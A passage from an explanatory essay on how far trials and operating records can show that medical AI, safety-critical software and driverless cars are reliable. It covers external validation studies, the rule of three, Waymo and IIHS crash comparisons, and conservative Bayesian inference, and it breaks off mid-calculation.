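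Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used the network to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics as they came in. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Yet Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in the Thai study at between 8% and 39%. The earlier test on stored images had been a good guide to the network's accuracy on the images it accepted, but it had not shown how many images the network would reject.

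Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a similar gap for chatbots, which identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did poorly when volunteers described the problems to them.

### A randomised trial of mammography

A system can be accurate and convenient without improving anyone's health. The MASAI trial in Sweden came closer to measuring the effect on patients by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

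The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's final screening). Counting the cancers found at screening would not have been enough, because a sensitive system may find more cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause harm, which raises its detection rate without benefiting patients.

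Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit was 1.18, so the system narrowly passed.

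ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated that AI reduces the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval also includes no change and a modest increase. There were about 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that AI found more cancers at screening is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the interval cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms, but two years of follow-up is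 too short to tell.

The Swedish trial shows that radiologists could do much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, put the reduction at 44% in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He also noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold outside Sweden.

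### How often performance falls

The cases so far are famous partly because something went wrong, so reviews give a better idea of what usually happens. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) found 77 studies of AI for medical images that allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average on external data, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop. In 60 of the 77 studies, the drop was 10% or less. Another review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), found that about 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% did worse by more than 10%.

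The typical drop is small, but about one system in four or five has a large one. These figures are probably too favourable, because they include only systems with published external tests. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require external validation, researchers may report one favourable site and omit the others.

Many developers never test their models on outside data. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) reviewed 110 models and found that developers had tested 109 of them only internally. The remaining model did hardly better than guessing on two outside groups of patients, with AUCs of 0.590 and 0.523.

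Averages can also hide how unpredictable a system's performance is at a new site. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found an average sensitivity of 92% in studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the review's prediction interval for sensitivity on external data, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, ran from 32% to 99%.

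How much accuracy a system keeps on outside data seems to depend on what it measures. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), several systems that use brain scans or recordings of brain activity kept nearly all their accuracy at another hospital. The accuracy of one that uses movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages it was not trained on.

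### The next site

The argument for relying on external trials is that a quirk of the development data can't easily explain good results at sites that had no part in development, provided the trials include enough cases and reliable correct answers. If the next site resembles those tested, the system should work there too.

The weak premise in generalizing from outside data is that the next site resembles the ones tested. A random split requires the stronger assumption that the next site resembles the development site. But nobody has a list of the ways two hospitals must be alike for results to carry over. Before the study of chest X-rays, few people would have thought to include the metal tokens. The hospitals that take part in research are also not a random sample, and many are large teaching hospitals.

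Testing a model at more sites helps, especially if the sites differ greatly. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted. The 95% prediction interval for this ratio at a new hospital ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so even after 24 tests the researchers could not say whether the model would predict far too many deaths there or far too few.

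External trials may also miss faults that depend on something all the sites have in common, however many sites they include. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network could do well at every hospital that uses these tubes but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. To find this fault, someone has to consider what the system is for and test it on untreated patients.

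### Validated for one place and time

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

Patients differ between centres. Among women with an ovarian tumour, the tumour was malignant in 26% of those at specialist cancer centres and 10% of those elsewhere. Measurements can also differ, even when everyone looks at the same image. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52.

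EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of how a model's performance can change over time. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Surgery had become safer, and surgeons may have been operating on patients they would once have turned away. The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, which means it still ranked patients about as well as before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore have missed the steady decline in the model's calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies.

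This argument applies to any test, since none guarantees how the thing tested will behave in a new place or a later year. Van Calster and colleagues still want more testing, and they want people to treat each result as a measurement of one setting at one time. Anyone who calls a system "validated" then needs to say where and when it was tested, just as a failure rate should be reported with its operating conditions.

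Their advice is to test a model locally before using it, keep monitoring it, and update it when its predictions drift. This is the best answer to the weak premise that a hospital resembles other hospitals, because a hospital that tests the model on its own recent patients no longer has to assume this. Epic's second sepsis model shows both the benefit and a complication. All four health systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not tell how well it works without the adjustment. Each hospital that adjusts the model also has, strictly speaking, a new model that nobody else has tested.

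Local testing is also difficult for small hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 2% of patients have the disease, the validation needs at least 5,000 patients, and far more to measure rare failures.

Monitoring a model becomes harder once staff act on its output. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, and nurses respond with early treatment, so only ten develop it instead of 30. In the records, the model will appear to overestimate the risk threefold. If the hospital then lowers the scores to match, nurses will stop treating these patients early and the number of cases will rise again. The hospital could avoid this by withholding the scores for some patients, but this may be unethical when staff already depend on them.

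### What regulators require

Regulators mostly approve a product once for all the hospitals that might buy it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The FDA has asked for more evidence when a device was the first of its kind. In 2018, it cleared the first autonomous system to screen for diabetic retinopathy after the maker ran a trial with 900 patients in primary care. The trial found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician.

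Many AI medical devices have no clinical performance study reported in their public FDA summaries. Windecker and colleagues examined the summaries for 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). The summaries reported a study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for 218 (24%). Only 41 of the 505 studies were prospective, meaning researchers followed patients forward from the start of the study, and only 12 were randomised. Makers may have done testing that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing a device may have no other evidence to consult.

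The rules now address changes over time. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker can then retrain the system without a new application if it stays within the plan and runs the tests described there. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to carry out a clinical evaluation of every device and monitor its performance after it goes on sale.

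Neither system generally requires a randomised trial to test whether patients do better, or a separate test at each hospital. That leaves local testing to the hospitals, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that many install sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally.

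## How much trouble-free operation is enough

Sepsis alarms and neural networks that read X-rays make mistakes often enough for researchers to count them in a few thousand patients. Aircraft flight controls and driverless taxis should fail so rarely that even a long trial may end without a dangerous failure. Engineers then need to know how low a failure rate they can infer from such a trial. For the most critical systems, a simple calculation shows that demonstrating the required rate would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

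### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. It gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an engineer needs enough cases that a system as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

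For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the engineer needs about 3/p cases without a failure for 95% confidence. To rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 cases and the shortcut gives 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same two multiples in its advice to assessors of industrial safety systems. For equipment that runs continuously, the engineer counts hours instead of cases.

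| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cases | 300 cases | 460 cases |
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases | 4,600 cases |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (530 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (530,000 years) |

The 95% confidence level describes the test more than the system. If 20 suppliers each submit a product that fails once in 1,000 cases, on average one of them will get through 3,000 cases without a failure and pass.

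A trial can allow for failures, but it then has to be longer. It needs about 4.7/p cases to allow for one failure and 6.3/p to allow for two. The engineer has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance, because someone who keeps extending a trial until the product passes will accept too many bad products.

The best-known requirement for civil aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

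### Test times for very reliable systems

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. The average wait would be about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such equipment, and that one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

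Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is reliability growth modelling, in which developers run a program until it fails, repair it, run it again, and use the trend to predict how reliable the repaired version will be. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment on six programs, one of which failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend to each program and extended it to the required failure rate. Even if the trends held that far, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

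Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain can cause failures extremely rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

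The other shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that seldom receives input. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives ten inputs a second in service, testing saves no time and still takes 1.14 million years. At one input an hour, it takes 32 years, and at one a day, about 16 months. But flight controls read their sensors ten or more times a second, and Butler and Finelli expected systems that receive inputs less often to take longer to process each one.

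All of this work concerned ordinary software. But the calculations don't depend on how the system works inside, so they apply unchanged to a neural network.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked a more direct question: how long is a system with a clean record likely to keep working? Suppose an observer knows nothing about the failure rate λ and begins by treating every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates are much less believable than low ones, and the observer gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over those weights gives

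P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours first.

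The rule of three gives a similar answer. A clean record of 1,000 hours rules out failure rates above about 1 in 333 hours, a limit far higher than 1 in a billion. Observers who had good reasons for confidence before the test will get better odds, but for rates that low, nearly all of their confidence has to come from those reasons rather than from the test.

Other writers later said Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could demonstrate reliability. Littlewood and Strigini denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail no more than once in ten million demands, and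 that of a proposed newer reactor no more than once in a billion.

They also criticised how aviation dealt with the problem. In their paraphrase, which some colleagues called a caricature, the software standard of the time required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". That method was mainly a controlled development process.

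### Conditions for using the rule

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical customer who has logs of about 100 million hours in which an operating system performed a safety function without failing, and who wants an assessor to accept the system for a new use on that basis. By the rule of three, the logs exclude failure rates above about 3 in 100 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood say this argument generally won't work, because the rule depends on conditions the customer has not shown to hold.

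The cases in the record must represent future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the record be identical to the distribution in future use, and they show by example why a close match is not enough. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's logs omit the mode because it isn't normal use. If the combination occurs now and then in the customer's equipment, the software will fail there, even if every other input matches the logs. The engine network with the spike would likewise fail on a ship that cruises at half load, however long it had run without failure on a ship that never does.

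A system can also depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody has listed. The developers of one moderately critical system had deliberately tried to avoid relying on satellite navigation signals, and they assured assessors that it did not rely on them. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the system soon stopped working properly.

The system and its probability of failure must stay the same throughout the record of operation and afterwards. The cases must also be independent, unlike successive camera frames from one foggy morning.

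Testers have to notice every failure. If they miss half of them, 3,000 apparently clean cases rule out only failure probabilities above 1 in 500, instead of those above 1 in 1,000.

No real system fully meets these conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a record is too short to support a claim even when every hour is relevant, it is certainly too short in practice.

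### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule to driverless cars. It starts from the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the fleet would cover in two months.

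Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution. It hardly affects the 11 billion either, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well. But the objection is correct for large improvements. For cars that cause 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles,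 which is too low, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

Another objection is that 100 cars is far too small a fleet. In the exchange with Strigini, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's figure of 400 years "just silly". Kalra and Paddock had estimated that 100 cars would take that long to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test drives could justify large-scale operation. A test with 100,000 cars would already be large-scale operation.

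### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo now has the kind of driving record that Kalra and Paddock thought a test fleet could not build up. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the taxis' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

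Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than expected from human drivers, a 94.82% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58.

Three is a small count, and luck could have made it lower or higher. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a range for the true average. Waymo would have had three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time if the true average for that distance were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. If the human figure of 58 is right, that range corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

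At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles it needed, and one of its cars was involved in a multi-vehicle collision that killed one person in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls it the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car with no human driver.

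A Waymo car can be involved in a fatal crash without causing the death. In August 2026, after the period these data cover, a driverless Waymo in Dallas was involved in another fatal crash. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that another vehicle had struck a pedestrian and thrown them into the Waymo's path. But the national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include such cases.

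Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result. The three serious crashes should include any fatal ones on the roads it compares, except where it could not obtain the police report. If one of the three was fatal, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 1% of the national death rate to nearly twice the national rate. If all three were fatal, the upper end is about three times the national rate. The data are therefore consistent with either a large reduction in deaths or an increase.

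The large drop in serious injuries is some evidence that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo adds that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but they depend on the software having no rare fault that tends to kill people, as Uber's software had in Tempe. Only a count of deaths over many more miles can test that directly.

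### Comparing with human drivers

The figure of 58 expected crashes is itself an estimate, and the choice of human benchmark can change the result of a comparison considerably.

Companies that operate driverless cars have to report even minor crashes to the US government, while human drivers often don't report them to the police. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports for *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police.

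Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count alone, it was between about 60% and 76% lower.

The judgement about which incidents people report affects the result more than chance does. The researchers thought that a little under a fifth of the incidents involving cars like Waymo's were reportable. If they had counted all of them, Waymo's rate would have been roughly 7 per million miles, well above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because it sets scraped bumpers against crashes serious enough for a police report, but it shows how much the result depends on the definition of a crash.

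The results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the average rate for the four cities. A count of two is compatible with a true average from 0.24 to 7.2, so the data could not show whether Waymo was much safer or much more dangerous there. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

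The San Francisco results are harder to explain. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with an injury. Some of the difference may be real, because a car can avoid most injuries and still have many minor collisions. But IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area as its benchmark, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Crashes are more common in those districts, so the weighting raises the human rate. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but its size depends on a statistical model.

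Across all the cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% reduction Waymo reports. Waymo's figure corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported by multiplying the police count by about 1.47. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should. The benchmark is unlikely to be wrong by enough to erase the advantage, since it would have to be more than six times too high (58 is 6.6 times the upper limit of 8.77).

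A mismatch in units can also distort the result. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed car per 100 miles. Crash rates for driverless fleets count the fleet's own crashed cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed cars per mile. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and an analyst who uses the first figure will make a driverless fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it should. RAND's 1.09 has a similar problem because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. It also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

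People may also disagree about which drivers to compare with. The average human crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without modern safety equipment. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for those in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare with, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average also changes over time, so a car that beats today's may not beat a later one. The US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

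### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo has had to recall its software over faults that appeared in service, one involving school buses and another closed freeways. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed one. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported in early 2026 that the cars were still illegally passing buses in Austin after several attempted fixes. Humanoid Liability reports that the school district documented more than 20 violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists another Austin case, from 12 January 2026, that the board is investigating.

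These violations would not appear in a count of injury crashes unless the car hit somebody. The rule of three works only if someone notices every failure, and the count of violations in Austin came from the school district rather than crash reports. A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still break a rule that protects children, because encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of all driving. Hundreds of millions of miles therefore include far fewer tests of how the cars behave around school buses, and nobody has published how many.

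The freeway recall concerns roads that Waymo's data and the IIHS study both exclude, so the crash record is not evidence about them.

Operation on public roads did expose these faults, as supporters of large trials can fairly point out, but only after passengers and schoolchildren had begun to depend on the cars.

### Simulation and near misses

If real miles accumulate too slowly, engineers can simulate them. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had changed the limits of what testing could show since their first paper. To support a claim of one failure in a billion demands, a protection system needs three billion tests without a failure. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers can finish in three and a half days.

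Even if there are enough tests, they may not be good enough. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have to trust both the software that feeds the system its simulated inputs and the "oracle", which checks whether each answer is right. If the simulated streets contain no school buses, or the oracle lacks the rule that cars must stop for them, a car that doesn't stop for school buses can pass three billion tests. Running more tests won't help, because they all share the same flaw.

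Simulation is much better at testing particular situations that are rare on real roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes, but the test cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because every case came from human driving.

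Because deaths are rare, engineers can also count near misses, such as hard braking to avoid a pedestrian. These are far more common, so engineers can measure their rate precisely in a short time. But to estimate the death rate from near misses, they must know how many near misses correspond to one death, and that ratio may differ between people and machines.

Waymo's figures show that the ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes does change. In its human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes were serious or fatal. At that rate, about ten of the roughly 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have been serious or fatal, but three were. One likely reason is a different mix of crashes. Intersection crashes fell by 96%, while front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of the remaining crashes. IIHS found that Waymo cars were 91% less likely than human drivers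 to run into the vehicle ahead, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

The human ratio was too pessimistic in this case, but it could be too optimistic for another system, and only a count of serious crashes would reveal that. Near-miss records may also be incomplete, because a car usually relies on its own sensors and software to make them and may not record a close encounter with a person it has failed to recognise. Near misses are useful for finding faults early, but they don't yet provide a trustworthy estimate of a death rate.

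### Changing the software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. Under a strict reading of the rule of three, the count would restart at every update, because a changed system may have a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini were particularly wary of repairs, because a bad one can make a system worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The repeated attempts to fix the school-bus problem support their caution.

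Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in road safety research. For example, studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers to measure the effect of the technology as a whole. Recent versions also account for most of the miles, because the fleet has grown quickly. These points are a good defence of the claim that Waymo's service has prevented injuries so far, but a weaker defence of any claim about a newly installed version.

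How much an update matters depends on what engineers want to show. Suppose the fleet drives five million miles a week. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so engineers need about 14 million miles without one to show that a new version is no worse, which the fleet can cover in three weeks. To show the same for deaths at the national rate, they need 275 million miles without a death, so the version would have to remain unchanged for more than a year. A company can therefore check each version for a large increase in serious injuries soon after release, but it can't do so for deaths unless it updates its cars much less often.

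### Deciding before the record exists

Even a perfect operating record comes too late to help decide whether to release the system. Strigini compares the problem to approving a new airliner. Most types of large airliner have turned out to be very safe, but the regulator has to decide whether the new type will be one of them or one of the few that kill many people before engineers correct the design.

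Waymo makes the same distinction. It describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and says the data are not meant to establish whether a car is safe enough. It decides that before each release using a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence includes simulations, tests of particular situations and hardware checks.

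Waymo also argues that good results after release build confidence in the process that approved it, and so in the cars' safety as the service expands into new areas. Littlewood and Strigini analysed such arguments in 1993. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and an observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Waymo has published results for five areas, which gives 6/7, or about 86%. This estimate is too low in that it ignores how much Waymo's engineers know about their cars, but too high in that it treats the five areas as independent tests when they share the same software. The five areas also get little snow, so Waymo's record and the human benchmark contain little evidence about driving in it.

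## How process, proof and trials can be combined

A regulator approving a new system usually has a long development file, a short operating record and perhaps proofs of a few properties. None of these establishes the failure rate alone, so the regulator has to combine them. People often do this by judgement, and they tend to underestimate how much a small doubt can weaken a strong claim.

### What a small doubt costs

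In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The experts considered the development process, tests and analysis of the code, but could not agree that this evidence supported the figure. A wider review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim, and the regulators accepted this finding.

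In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work out when a cautious claim about a system's failure rate can be treated as true. Some people at the time were fairly confident that a system would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so they felt that a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

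Suppose an assessor has a doubt x about the claim that the failure probability is at most y. With 99% confidence in the claim, for example, x is 0.01. In the least favourable case that fits this belief, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next case is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or about 1 in 91. The 1% doubt contributes ten times as much to the bound as the claimed failure probability. The Sizewell assessors would have needed 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to support a figure of 1 in 1,000. The bound is never smaller than the doubt, x, so supporting a claim of one in a billion would require a doubt of less than one in a billion, which nobody could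 reach by reading development records.

The chance that an assessor is wrong about a system can account for most of its risk, even if the system would not then fail every time. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, and the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, then accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of which comes from the bad models. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment before operation can be.

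A short trial removes much of this doubt, because very bad systems fail early. With 99% confidence that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 2,000, the bound on the overall probability of failure is about 1 in 95 before any testing. It improves to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 representative cases without a failure. Without any prior confidence, the same 50 cases would rule out only failure probabilities above about 1 in 17, by the rule of three.

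However many cases without failure follow, the bound never falls below the 1 in 2,000 that the assessor started with. To lower it, the assessor must also state some confidence in a lower failure probability, or give some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable believing that a system has no faults, at least for a very simple program with some formal verification. Such a belief is much harder to justify for a network that finds pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets in which errors persisted.

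### Starting from a cautious belief

Bayesian inference is the standard way to update a belief with new results. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and adjusts it as trial results come in. Evidence from process and proof can go into the prior. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when a trial has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior.

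In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to make only one or two statements that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Human drivers have a death rate of p = 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the authors imagine a company that aims for a rate 100 times lower, ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles. Before the road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the company has met this target. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is no worse than human drivers.

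If the test drives cause no deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly ε and 10% on a rate just above p. The odds in favour of the car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. A car with death rate r completes n miles without a death with probability of about e^(−rn), so n clean miles multiply the odds by e^((p − ε)n). They need to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes

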